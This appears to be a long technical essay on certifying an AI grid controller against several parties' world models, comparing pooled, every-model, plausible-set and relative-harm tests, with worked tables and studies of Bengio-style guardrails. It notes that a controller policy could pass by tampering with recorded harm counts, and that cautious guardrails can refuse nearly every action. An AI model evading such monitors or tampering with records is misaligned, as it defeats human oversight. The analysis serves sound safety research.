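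Whoever chooses how finely to describe the outcomes can therefore change the verdict. Dietrich and List give protection against this manipulation as one reason to pool event by event. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains that with more than two outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that works event by event and keeps any opinion that everyone shares.

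The other two axioms concern independence and updating. Suppose a grid has two backup generators. A thinks each has a 10% chance of failing, B thinks each has a 50% chance, and both think the failures are independent. With equal weights, the pools give these results:

| Probability | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| First generator fails | 30% | 25% |
| Both fail | 13% | 6.25% |
| Second fails once the first has, if the parties pool and then update | 43% | 25% |
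| Second fails once the first has, if the parties update and then pool | 30% | 25% |

Both parties think the failures are independent, but the linear pool makes them correlated. It gives a 13% chance that both generators fail, while independent failures with a 30% chance each would give 9%. The logarithmic pool keeps the failures independent, but only for separate components such as these generators. Dietrich and List note that neither pool preserves every judgement of independence unless one party has all the weight.

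The correlation is an advantage for safety. It comes from the hidden variable, because a failure of the first generator suggests that B's model is right and that the second generator is unreliable too. A second generator therefore protects the grid less when nobody knows how reliable the generators are. The logarithmic pool leaves out this correlation and gives less than half the mixture's probability of losing both generators.

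The last two rows concern updating. Statisticians call a pool externally Bayesian if the parties get the same result whether they pool before or after updating on shared evidence. The logarithmic pool has this property, but the linear pool with fixed weights does not. Dietrich and List warn that when the order matters, someone could influence the result by choosing when to release information. The linear pool can avoid this problem if its weights change with the evidence.

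Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the order of pooling and updating ought to matter when the parties start from different beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is sure there will be a severe one. When news arrives that an outbreak has begun, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Somebody who sees only these new opinions might trust them equally, but the original forecasts give a reason to trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak unlikely. Yang therefore requires that the order make no difference only in cases where the parties had agreed on the probability of every outcome that the news rules out. Together with standard assumptions about unanimity and rational choice, this requirement leads to the linear pool.

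The only pooling rules that work event by event, preserve unanimous opinions and are externally Bayesian are those that give one party all the weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a reply from the statistician Dennis Lindley and others that a pooled distribution is nobody's actual belief, so it need not behave like one person's.

Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure but not as the best use of evidence. They prefer the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same information, and a third method, which multiplies probabilities, when each party has private information. The third method can reproduce the earlier two-fault case, where separate estimates of 9 combined into about 16. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart found conditions under which a full Bayesian treatment of the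 parties' opinions gives the logarithmic pool, though they call those conditions restrictive. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), however, notes that an argument from the accuracy of the pooled beliefs favours the linear pool.

A verifier has good reasons to prefer the linear pool. The verifier's verdict concerns the probability of one event, harm, which should not depend on how the modeller divides up the causes. The linear pool also gives each party a guarantee, and the parties can address its main defect by updating the weights.

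### Choosing the starting weights

The result of equal weighting depends on who counts as a party, even though equal weights are the obvious choice for representing everyone fairly. In the grid example, equal weights give Q an average of 14.3, which is too high. If two of A's subsidiaries join as separate parties and submit copies of A's model, the five predictions are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 40. Their average is 9, so Q passes. Counting identical models only once would prevent this, unless the subsidiaries made trivial changes to their copies.

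Weights can reflect expertise instead. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Equal weights give an average of 50%. If the third does not work directly on polio and so gets a weight of 0.2, while the others get 0.4 each, the weighted average is 46%.

In a mixture, each weight has to apply to a party's entire model, even though the party's expertise is often narrower. An engineer may know most about frost and a security specialist most about cyberattacks. But Dietrich and List show that if each party's weight varies by event, the pooled probabilities may not add up. For example, the separate risks from frost and cyberattacks can sum to more than the total risk from both, or to less.

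Weights based on track records are less subjective, but a track record is hard to build for rare disasters. Koliander and colleagues also mention methods that set weights by how closely the opinions agree. These methods need no outcomes, but they are risky in a safety test because C would lose influence over Q simply for being the only party to predict 40. Her prediction matters most if she has noticed a fault that the others missed.

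The parties could also bargain over the weights. Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, then the policy is the best one for a mixture with some set of weights. If the parties care only about the harm that their own models predict, they can therefore reach any such policy by negotiating weights. The proof assumes that the AI system can choose between policies at random before it starts.

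Weights set by bargaining reflect the parties' power and patience as well as the evidence, but the limit ε/w_j still holds because its proof does not depend on how the weights were chosen. A party that concedes weight can calculate exactly how much protection it is giving up.

Suppose the parties cut C's weight to 0.1 and give A and B 0.45 each. The next table compares the results with those from equal weights and from an equal-weight logarithmic pool that distinguishes only harm from no harm.

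| Policy | Linear, equal weights | Linear, C's weight cut to 0.1 | Logarithmic, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| Q | 14.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| R | 6.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| S | 20.7 | 27.2 | 12.2 |

*Years with harm per 10,000 years. A policy passes at 10 or below.*

The new average for Q is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.35, so it passes. C's limit has risen from 30 to 100, so her prediction of 40 no longer blocks the policy. Q would have passed under the logarithmic pool even with the original weights.

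If A and B share the remaining weight equally, Q passes whenever C's weight is below about 0.22. The region would then choose Q over R and save another £10m a year. Whoever gains from those savings could afford to pay C to accept a lower weight, even though C predicts that switching from R to Q would raise the number of years with harm from 3 to 40 in every 10,000.

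## Requiring the policy to pass under every party's model

Under the every-model test, the parties agree on one safety specification, and each submits its own world model. The verifier searches for a separate certificate for each model, and the policy passes only if every search succeeds. The parties therefore don't have to negotiate how to weight the models. Each party can check the certificate for its own model with software it trusts, and none has to accept anyone else's predictions. If another party joins, the verifier needs one more certificate, and the existing ones remain valid.

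A policy that fails verification is not necessarily unsafe. Suppose B's model predicts harm in 3 of every 10,000 years under policy R, but the verifier can only show that the figure is between 2 and 14. R then fails because the top of that range exceeds the limit of 10. A party with an unusually complicated model can therefore block a policy that it expects to cause little harm.

### What the models must have in common

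Critch calls two models "compatible" if any policy for one is also a policy for the other, which requires the same actions, observations and number of steps. A policy only reads observations and chooses actions, so each party can describe the underlying state of the world differently. A might model voltages and cable temperatures, while C models towns, hospitals and fuel for emergency generators. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of guaranteed safe AI is narrower because all its world models use the same set of states.

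Even making each party's model compatible with the controller takes some work. If the controller reads a river gauge, party A's model has to predict the gauge's readings, even if A thinks the river has nothing to do with blackouts.

A shared specification requires more, because "a year with a deadly blackout" must be defined in every model. Each party needs a translation, a rule that marks every possible history in its model as harm or no harm. A's model contains no people, so A's translation might count a year as harmful if a hospital loses power for six hours. That rule is a prediction about when hospital outages kill people. Changing six hours to twelve would lower A's figure for every policy without changing A's model of the grid. The parties could catch some of these problems by applying all the translations to the same past blackouts and comparing the results.

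They could also define harm by something that every model already contains, such as an official count of deaths that the controller receives as an observation. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) warn that as long as the recording works, a theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when somebody records it fit the data equally well. If the specification refers only to the count, a policy that interferes with the count could pass.

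### Checking certificates without sharing secrets

The company that sells the controller may refuse to reveal how it works, and the parties may refuse to take its word that the controller is safe. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Dalrymple suggested in 2024 that mutually distrusting organisations might verify AI systems this way, using a "substantial but declining" amount of computation.

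Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, built a prototype for checking software that its owner wants to keep secret. The owner first publishes a commitment, which is data that fixes the system without revealing it, and then publishes a certificate with a proof that the certificate is valid for the committed system. For the every-model test, the company could commit to one policy and give all the parties proofs that refer to the same commitment, so it could not show a cautious policy to A and a different one to C. The parties would still need evidence that the controller on the grid is the one the company committed to, a problem that Ammann lists among those needing further work.

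Existing methods are a long way from certifying a grid. Within two hours, the prototype could handle systems with about 4,000 possible states, or about two million if simple linear rules describe the system. It proves statements about sequences of events, such as that a computer will not wait forever for a connection, but it does not bound probabilities. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) proved properties of secret neural networks with more than 2.9 million parameters. Each proof took five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. But they mainly proved that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer, and proving this requires no world model.

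This would be harder if C also had to keep its model secret, perhaps because it lists the grid's weakest points. The company cannot prove anything about a model it has not seen, so either someone would have to hold both the policy and the model, or the two sides would need an additional method for computing jointly on their secrets. Berrang and colleagues also warn that a public certificate can reveal the secret system, and they leave that problem open.

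### If at least one model is right

Let p* be the true probability of harm from a policy that has passed. If party j's model predicts it correctly or overstates it, then

p* ≤ p_j ≤ ε

Nobody needs to know which party j is, and j's model needs to be right only about the approved policy. For example, C could be completely wrong about Q and still secure the guarantee for P.

Bengio and colleagues argue for this kind of caution by imagining a committee whose members have theories that fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, so the others can outvote the correct member even when only that member sees the danger. The highest estimate of the danger is always at least as high as the correct member's, so a policy that keeps the highest estimate within the threshold is safe enough, whoever is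 right.

For example, suppose nine members expect a policy to cause harm in 1 year out of 10,000, and the tenth expects harm in 40 years out of 10,000. The average is 4.9, which passes a threshold of 10. If the tenth member is right, the policy causes harm four times as often as the threshold allows.

Someone who thinks all ten members are equally likely to be right could reasonably reply that her own probability of harm, 4.9 in 10,000, is low enough. The committee argument should persuade her only if she wants to limit the true frequency of harm as well as her own expectation of it. She might want that if many regions plan to install the same controller, because they would all suffer the higher frequency together if the tenth member were right. She might also come to doubt that the ten are equally likely to be right. The argument is weaker for real parties, whose models may not fit the evidence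 equally well, and Bengio and colleagues discount theories that fit it badly.

The guarantee fails if every model understates the harm. Suppose A, B and C all took their winter temperatures from records that leave out the worst frosts. They predict 8, 9 and 9 for P, but the true figure is 25. P then has three valid certificates but is more dangerous than the human operators. If all the models overstate the harm, the guarantee holds, but the test may reject policies that are safe enough.

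Adding parties protects against shared mistakes only if the parties make their mistakes independently. If each of three models has a 10% chance of understating the harm, the chance that all three do so is 0.1% when the errors are unrelated, but 10% when they have a single cause. Let q be an observer's probability that every model understates the harm. She can then be sure only that her overall probability of harm is at most

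(1 − q)ε + q

With q at 1% and ε at 0.1%, this is about 1.1%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility of a shared mistake. Lowering the threshold would barely help, so the parties would do better to include someone who works from different data.

### Passing by lottery

Two policies that fail the every-model test can pass when combined. Suppose A predicts 12 years with harm for one policy and 3 for another, while B predicts 3 and 12. At a threshold of 10, each policy fails in one model. Now suppose that the controller flips a fair coin before it starts and follows the chosen policy from then on. Both parties predict

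½ × 12 + ½ × 3 = 7.5

so the combination passes. Critch allows such lotteries, on the condition that the random draw affects the world only through the policy it selects. Each party's prediction for the lottery is then the average of its predictions for the policies, weighted by their chances of selection.

The grid example contains a lottery of this kind. Without P, no single policy passes, but a lottery with an 81.5% chance of R and an 18.5% chance of Q does. A predicts 9.97 for it, B predicts 2.82 and C predicts 9.85. This is a strange result for C. She predicts only 3 for R and considers it safe, but R fails the test because A predicts 12 for it. Mixing in Q brings A's prediction down to just under 10, so the lottery passes, although C considers it three times as dangerous as R.

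The lottery meets the threshold in every model only before the draw. Afterwards, the region runs either R, which is too dangerous in A's model, or Q, which is far too dangerous in C's. If Q is drawn and the controller stays in place for 30 years, the region faces an unacceptable risk in C's model for all that time, even though Q had only an 18.5% chance of selection. A fresh draw every year would keep the long-run frequency of harm within the threshold in all three models, provided that switching policies causes no harm. Alternatively, the parties could require every policy the lottery might select to pass in every model.

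Lotteries do not always help. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that every lottery over a finite list of policies fails exactly when some set of weights makes every policy on the list fail the mixture test. In the grid example without P, weights of 0.77 for A, 0 for B and 0.23 for C give every remaining policy an average above 9.9, so no lottery would have passed at a threshold of 9.9.

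### When nothing passes

If the region rules out lotteries and nobody proposes P, no policy passes. The human operators then stay in charge, even though every party, including A, considers R safer.

An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows how caution can lead to constant refusal. In a simulated game, a program repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain payoffs, and any payoff above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail blocked an option if any of the theories it used gave too high a probability of an explosion. With a large set of theories, it blocked almost everything, so the program rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, the program caused no explosions under strict limits but frequent ones under looser limits.

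If the guardrail blocked all ten options, the game ended and no further harm was possible. But somebody still has to run a grid after a guardrail refuses every option. As Dalrymple puts it, a system's safety does not matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives".

### Measuring harm against the fallback

A relative specification builds the alternative into the definition of harm. To apply the sample specification from ARIA's 2024 thesis, the world model first fixes all the unknowns, such as the weather and equipment faults. It then works out what would happen with the AI controller and what would happen if the controller did nothing. The policy passes if

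P(someone is harmed with the controller who would be unharmed without it) < 0.0001

Ammann's 2026 thesis still gives a limit relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification.

This might let R pass, but A's predictions of 12 years with harm under R and 20 under manual operation aren't enough to tell. For simplicity, this example counts years instead of people. R causes no new years with harm if it fails only in storms that human operators couldn't have handled either, but it causes 12 if it fails only in years when they would have coped. At a threshold of 10, R passes in A's model if at least 2 of its 12 years with harm would also have had harm under manual operation. ARIA's limit is ten times stricter, so this would have to be true of nearly all 12. The parties' models therefore need to predict what would have happened in the same year under the other arrangement, which two models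 can disagree about even if they agree on how often each arrangement fails.

The parties must also decide what counts as doing nothing. Leaving the human operators in charge is a reasonable baseline. But if the baseline is an installed controller that sends no commands, the power goes out, and almost any policy looks harmless by comparison.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a different definition, in which an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default level and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default is a year without a deadly blackout. R would then count as causing harm in a storm blackout that P could have prevented, even if the human operators could not have.

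A simpler approach is to compare totals, and approve a policy if no party expects more harm from it than from the fallback:

p_i(policy) ≤ p_i(fallback) for every i

| Option | A | B | C | At most 10 in every model? | No worse than manual operation in any model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 | 2 | 40 | no | no |
| R | 12 | 3 | 3 | no | yes |
| S | 30 | 30 | 2 | no | no |
| Lottery: 81.5% R, 18.5% Q | 9.97 | 2.82 | 9.85 | yes | yes |
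| Manual operation | 20 | 20 | 20 | no | yes |

*Predicted years with harm per 10,000 years, if nobody proposes P.*

The fallback always passes this comparison, so the passing set is never empty. But a poor fallback sets a low standard. A policy that everyone expects to cause harm in 19 years out of 10,000 would pass. The parties may also disagree about how often the fallback causes harm. If A thought that the human operators caused harm in only 5 years out of 10,000, R would fail again.

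### Changing the threshold, the task or the fallback

Raising the threshold to 12 would admit R and still exclude Q and S, but it would weaken the guarantee for every later policy. If the parties raise the threshold whenever nothing passes, it no longer limits anything. They could instead agree in advance on an exception, such as taking the policy whose highest predicted harm is lowest when none meets the threshold of 10, provided that every party expects less harm from it than from the fallback. In this case, the exception would select R.

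Narrowing the controller's task can make a certificate easier to obtain, but it may also return the most dangerous work to the fallback. Suppose A expects 8 of R's 12 harmful years to come from winter blackouts and 4 from summer ones, compared with 15 and 5 under manual operation. If R runs the grid only in summer, it accounts for only 4 harmful years and passes in A's model. But human operators then run the grid every winter, so A expects 4 + 15 = 19 harmful years in total, compared with 12 if R runs all year.

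The parties can also approve a system for a limited period, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, after which it must pass again or hand over to a safe mode. This helps if the parties disagree mainly about the distant future. However, the risk threshold has to shrink with the period, because twelve monthly certificates that each allowed a risk of 10 in 10,000 would together allow about 120 in 10,000 over the year.

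A better fallback reduces what is lost when a policy is refused, and it can also make approval easier. Dalrymple's thesis describes a design with a simple backup controller that only returns the system to a safe state. Before the main controller takes any action, a fast verifier checks that the backup could very likely still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The check before the previous action already established that the backup can recover, so the safety argument holds from one step to the next.

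Under the every-model test, this check would have to succeed in each party's model before every action. This requires a lot of checking, but the parties would no longer need to agree on how well the main controller performs. A and C might make very different predictions about Q and still agree that cutting power to a few factories would keep the rest of the grid running. If one party's model often predicts that the backup could not recover, the backup will take over often, and the region will lose much of the saving that made the AI controller attractive.

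## Counting only the models that fit the evidence

Neither the every-model test nor a mixture with fixed weights depends on how accurate each model has been. C can block Q under the every-model test even if C's model has been wrong about everything so far, and A and B can outvote C under the mixture even if C's model has been right. The parties could instead weight the models by how well they predicted what has happened, drop any with too little weight, and require a policy to meet the threshold in all the rest.

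### Updating the weights

Suppose A's and B's models start with weights of 0.5 each. A cable then fails in a mild week, an event to which A's model had given a probability of 0.2 and B's 0.05. Multiplying each weight by that probability gives 0.1 and 0.025. These add up to 0.125, and dividing by the total gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In general, if party i's model gave the observation a probability of L_i,

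new w_i = w_i L_i / Σ w_j L_j

Only the ratio of the probabilities matters. A's model gave the failure four times the probability that B's did, so the odds of A's model over B's moved from 1:1 to 4:1. Another such failure would move them to 16:1.

Updating also fixes the linear pool's main defect. In the example of the two backup generators, the first failure changes the weights from 1/2 each to 1/6 for A and 5/6 for B. The parties then put the chance of a second failure at 43%, whether they pool or update first.

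A party could gain unfair weight by submitting a model that has memorised past records. The parties can prevent this by counting only observations that the modellers had not seen when they submitted their models.

### The plausible set

The parties still have to decide how little weight is too little. Bengio and colleagues use a rule from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which builds on an earlier design by Cohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. List the models from the highest weight to the lowest, choose a number α between 0 and 1, and keep the nth model if

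w_n ≥ α (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

The models that remain form the plausible set. Suppose the data have given A's model a weight of 0.6, B's 0.3 and C's 0.1, and α is 0.2. The rule keeps A's model. It also keeps B's, whose weight is a third of the combined 0.9 for A and B. It drops C's, whose weight is 0.1 of the combined 1 for all three, which is less than α. The verifier then ignores C's prediction of 40 for Q, so Q passes along with P. R still fails because A's model predicts 12.

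| α | Models kept | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/3 | A | P, Q |
| Above 0.1, up to 1/3 | A, B | P, Q |
| 0.1 or below | A, B, C | P |

When α is 1, the rule keeps only the model with the most weight, so a policy has to pass only in that model. When α is no higher than the smallest weight, the rule keeps every model and is the same as the every-model test.

R would also pass under a mixture with the same weights, at 8.4 years with harm per 10,000. But the plausible set can be less strict than the mixture, because it ignores how much harm a dropped model predicted. If C had predicted 100 years with harm under Q instead of 40, the mixture's figure would have risen to 11.2, and Q would have failed under the mixture but still passed under the plausible set.

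The rule can also keep some parties and drop others that have the same weight. If ten parties have equal weights and α is 0.2, it keeps only five, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. For all n parties to start in the set with equal weights, α must be 1/n or less.

### What the harm bound guarantees

Let w* be the true model's starting weight, and let δ be the chance of failure that the parties will accept. Bengio and colleagues proved that if

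α < δ w*

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest prediction in the plausible set. The bound covers every moment and every action under consideration, so the parties can recheck the data as often as they like.

The proof follows one quantity, 1 divided by the true model's weight. Suppose A's model is the true one in the cable example. The cable fails with probability 0.2, which raises A's weight to 0.8, or holds with probability 0.8, which lowers it to about 0.457. The quantity starts at 2 and moves to 1.25 or 2.1875. On average,

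0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 2.1875 = 2

so it stays where it was. Bengio and colleagues show that this average can never rise, and they compare the quantity to a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from a share, the chance that its price ever multiplies by 1/δ is at most δ. Otherwise, people could make money on average by buying it and waiting for that moment.

The true model's weight therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δw*. While it stays at or above that level, it exceeds α. The rule keeps every model with a weight of at least α, because the weights never add up to more than 1.

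An α of 0.2 is far too high for this guarantee to be useful on the grid. If the three parties started with equal weights, δ would have to be above 0.6, so the bound would allow a 60% chance of dropping the true model. For a δ of 5%, α must be below 1/60. C's weight of 0.1 then keeps C's model in the set, and only P passes. The rule would drop C's model only after observations that were, on average, about 30 times as probable under the other two models.

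Even 5% is large compared with a harm threshold of 0.1%. To bring δ down to 0.1%, the parties need an α below 1/3,000. C's model would then still be counted until the evidence against it reached a factor of about 1,500, which would nearly refute it.

The bound also assumes that one of the models is true. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can go wrong if none is. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% under one model and 40% under the other. Each toss changes the odds between the models by a factor of 1.5, so with an α of 0.2, the rule drops a model whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least four in the other model's favour. As the tosses continue, the difference keeps swinging far enough in both directions that each model repeatedly leaves the set and returns.

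A longer list is more likely to contain a model close to the truth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that weighs rival scientific theories, suggests including every theory human scientists have put forward. But each addition leaves less starting weight for the others, so α has to fall as the list grows.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested this rule in the game where a cautious guardrail blocked almost everything. They called it the exploding bandit, after the one-armed bandits in casinos, and ran 10,000 rounds of up to 25 steps each. Each of the ten actions had some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward. An action's average reward was the number of its features on the list, and random noise moved the actual reward up or down. High rewards set off the explosions,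 so the actions with the highest average reward were also the most dangerous.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists. The program treated each as a theory, gave them equal weights at the start and updated the weights after every payoff. The guardrails differed in how they estimated the risk of an explosion.

| Source of the estimate | Strict limit | Looser limit, up to 10% per step |
|---|---|---|
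| True theory | almost no explosions | many explosions at 10% |
| Mixture | no explosions | frequent explosions, generally lower payoffs than with the true theory |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | few actions blocked, frequent explosions, higher payoffs | so many early explosions at 10% that payoffs began to fall |
| Plausible set, middling α | similar to the mixture | similar to the mixture |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | almost everything blocked, few explosions, low payoffs | much the same |

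Even the guardrail with the exact risks often failed at a limit of 10%, because a run of 25 steps with a 10% risk at each step ends in an explosion 93% of the time. With middling values of α, the plausible set did not clearly improve on the mixture. It sometimes had more explosions and lower payoffs, and sometimes fewer explosions and higher payoffs.

Each theory started with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 1 in 20,000. At that end of the range, the guardrail kept the program safe by refusing nearly everything. A variant that used the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm was similarly cautious. On the grid, it would judge Q by C's model, because 0.1 × 40 is larger than 0.6 × 1 or 0.3 × 2.

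In another test, the program chose actions at random with no guardrail, and the researchers compared the highest risk estimate from the plausible set with the true risk. With larger values of α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But it was usually too low for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

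A system with a tiny α can still act. Cohen and colleagues simulated a program that learned to imitate a travel agent choosing restaurants for fussy clients. It had about half a million models of the agent and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, and it asked her to choose whenever the plausible models' predictions differed too much. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The program had much more data than 25 payoffs, and each of the agent's choices was direct evidence about what it needed to know.

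### Later guardrails

Bengio has since become scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI, a system proposed in 2025. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would predict the consequences of other AI systems' actions and block those that look too dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested putting a confidence interval around each estimate of harm and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide.

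*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, in which the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with staying silent. The guardrail's estimate approximates an average over hypotheses, weighted by the evidence, so the majority can again outweigh a minority hypothesis that correctly predicts harm.

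Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. They leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes from its argument. C and A disagree about these two issues, insufficient data and honest mistakes.

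Other researchers have kept the worst-case criterion. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies agents whose hypotheses can contain Knightian uncertainty. Such an agent judges each policy by how it performs under the least favourable model the agent has not ruled out.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that, in tests on agents built from language models, giving a world model's predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Blocking actions on the basis of predictions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. Blocking could also reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and it required much more computation.

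### Disputes that data cannot settle

If two models give every observation the same probability, the ratio of their weights never changes, however much data arrives. This is a serious problem for rare disasters. All three parties predict harm in 20 of every 10,000 years under manual operation, so counting blackouts under the human operators would never favour one party's model over another's. The parties disagree about what would happen under Q, and only running Q would produce direct evidence of that.

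Even then, the evidence would come slowly. If A's and C's models started with equal weights, a hundred years without harm under Q would move A's weight only to about 0.6 and C's to about 0.4. With a 95% guarantee, the rule would need about 940 such years to drop C's model. A single year with harm would multiply the odds in favour of C's model by 40, but the harm would already have happened.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an extreme version of the problem. If a learner considers every computable theory, its confidence that nothing bad will ever happen can grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future typically rises much sooner, which is a reason to approve policies for short periods.

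Everyday data can also decide the dispute for the wrong reason. Suppose C is right about frost but forecasts daily demand slightly worse than A, so each day's demand is 1% less probable under C's model than under A's. After a year, the odds against C's model are about 39 to 1. The rule may then drop its warning about Q because of errors unrelated to Q.

C could fix this by copying A's demand forecasts and keeping its own predictions about frost. The two models would then fit the everyday data equally well. But a party with an unfounded fear could do the same, and no amount of everyday data would remove its model. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, because some theories that fit even a very large dataset may treat harmless actions as harmful. In such disputes, the verdict depends on α and the starting weights, which the parties have to agree on because the data don't determine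 them.

Keeping models that the data cannot separate could let a guardrail block the first attempt to tamper with records of harm. A theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm keep the same ratio of weights until somebody tampers with the records, and the theory about harm loses weight only after that. With a small enough α, both theories are therefore very likely to still be in the set the guardrail uses when the first failure occurs.

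The parties can also look for observations that their models predict differently. Suppose A's model gives a backup generator a 98% chance of starting in severe frost, and B's gives it 2%. One test in a cold chamber would shift the odds between the models by a factor of 49, without risking a blackout. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes training an AI system to find such experiments by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty about the rival theories. This works for disputes about components, but it helps less if the parties agree about every component and disagree about how the whole grid behaves in a situation nobody can reproduce.

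### When run-time data contradict a model

New data can discredit the model a certificate depends on without making the certificate's proof wrong, so the parties need a rule for when to stop relying on that model.

Under the plausible-set test, a model that has dropped out can return. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with α at 0.2 and Q in operation. If something then happens that was three times as probable under C's model as under A's or B's, the weights become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, C's model re-enters the set, and Q no longer passes. The region could switch to P at once if the verifier had already certified P in C's model. This is a reason to verify at least one policy in every model, including those the rule has dropped.

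The weights cannot show that all the models are wrong, because they always add up to 1. If every model predicts badly, the least bad one still gets most of the weight. The parties therefore need a separate check on each model, and the share-price argument provides one. They agree in advance on a rival forecast, perhaps a deliberately vague one, and track how many times more probable the data were under the rival than under the model. If the model is right, this ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The parties stop relying on a model's certificates once its ratio reaches 100, and they have no guarantee if every model fails the check.

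A failed check should not automatically let new policies through. If C's model fails because of its demand forecasts, removing it would admit Q before C could correct the error. Until C submits a new version, the region could keep to policies that had already passed in C's model.

Someone also has to take over when the guarantees no longer hold. Ebtekar and Cohen designed an agent that hands control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted AI system, whenever the reward it expects falls below a fixed level, and takes control back when the expected reward recovers. They proved that if a short computer program could recognise a kind of event, that kind of event will not happen under the agent's control unless it has already happened under a mentor's. This result makes the agent safe only if the mentors act safely.

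On the grid, the mentors would be the human operators, under whom all three parties expect harm in 20 years out of 10,000. B predicts 9 for P. If false alarms put the operators in charge a tenth of the time, and risk is proportional to time, B's prediction for the whole arrangement becomes

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.1

which is over the threshold. The verifier therefore has to certify the policy together with the rule for withdrawing it.

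## How hard it is to find a policy that passes

The grid's engineers brought four finished policies, so the parties only had to check them. Finding a policy is usually much harder than checking one, and how hard it is depends on which test the policy has to pass.

### Checking a given policy

Suppose each party's model has a finite number of states and the policy has a finite memory. Once the verifier puts the policy into A's model, no choices remain, and each combination of a state and a memory setting leads to each possible next combination with a known probability. The verifier can then calculate the probability of harm by solving linear equations, one for each combination. A model with 10,000 states and a policy with 8 memory settings give 80,000 equations, which an ordinary computer can handle.

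The every-model test repeats this calculation for each party. The mixture test does the same and then averages the results, so both tests take about the same amount of computation for a given policy. With three parties, that is roughly three times as much as for one consensus model of similar size. The number of states is a bigger problem, because 100 switches that can each be open or closed have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. For models that large, the verifier can compute only bounds.

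### Searching with one model or several

The simplest search uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. If the controller can observe the state, a computer can find the safest policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The policy needs no memory beyond a clock, because the current state contains everything else relevant. The consensus test uses this search when the controller sees the whole state.

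The mixture adds a variable recording whose model was drawn, which the controller cannot see. The mixture is therefore a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

The every-model test requires one policy to do well in every model, with no random draw among the models and no weights on them. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced the corresponding formal model, a set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different probabilities. Its example is a treatment for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. The treatment can change as a patient responds, but it has to work for both groups.

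### Identify the model, then act

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates the problem with a card game. A deck has three cards of two types. In model 1, two are type 1, and in model 2, two are type 2. The player can draw a card and put it back before guessing which type is more common. Here a wrong guess counts as harm.

If the parties adopt model 1 as their consensus, the best policy is to guess type 1 immediately. This guess is always right in model 1 and always wrong in model 2.

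Now suppose the player gets exactly one draw. Guessing the type she drew is right with probability 2/3 in both models, and no policy has a better worst case. But a different policy is best for a mixture that gives model 1 a weight of 1/4 and model 2 a weight of 3/4. Drawing a type 2 card raises the probability of model 2 to 6/7, while drawing a type 1 card lowers it only to 3/5. Model 2 is more likely either way, so the best policy ignores the card and guesses type 2. It is right 3/4 of the time on average, but never in model 1.

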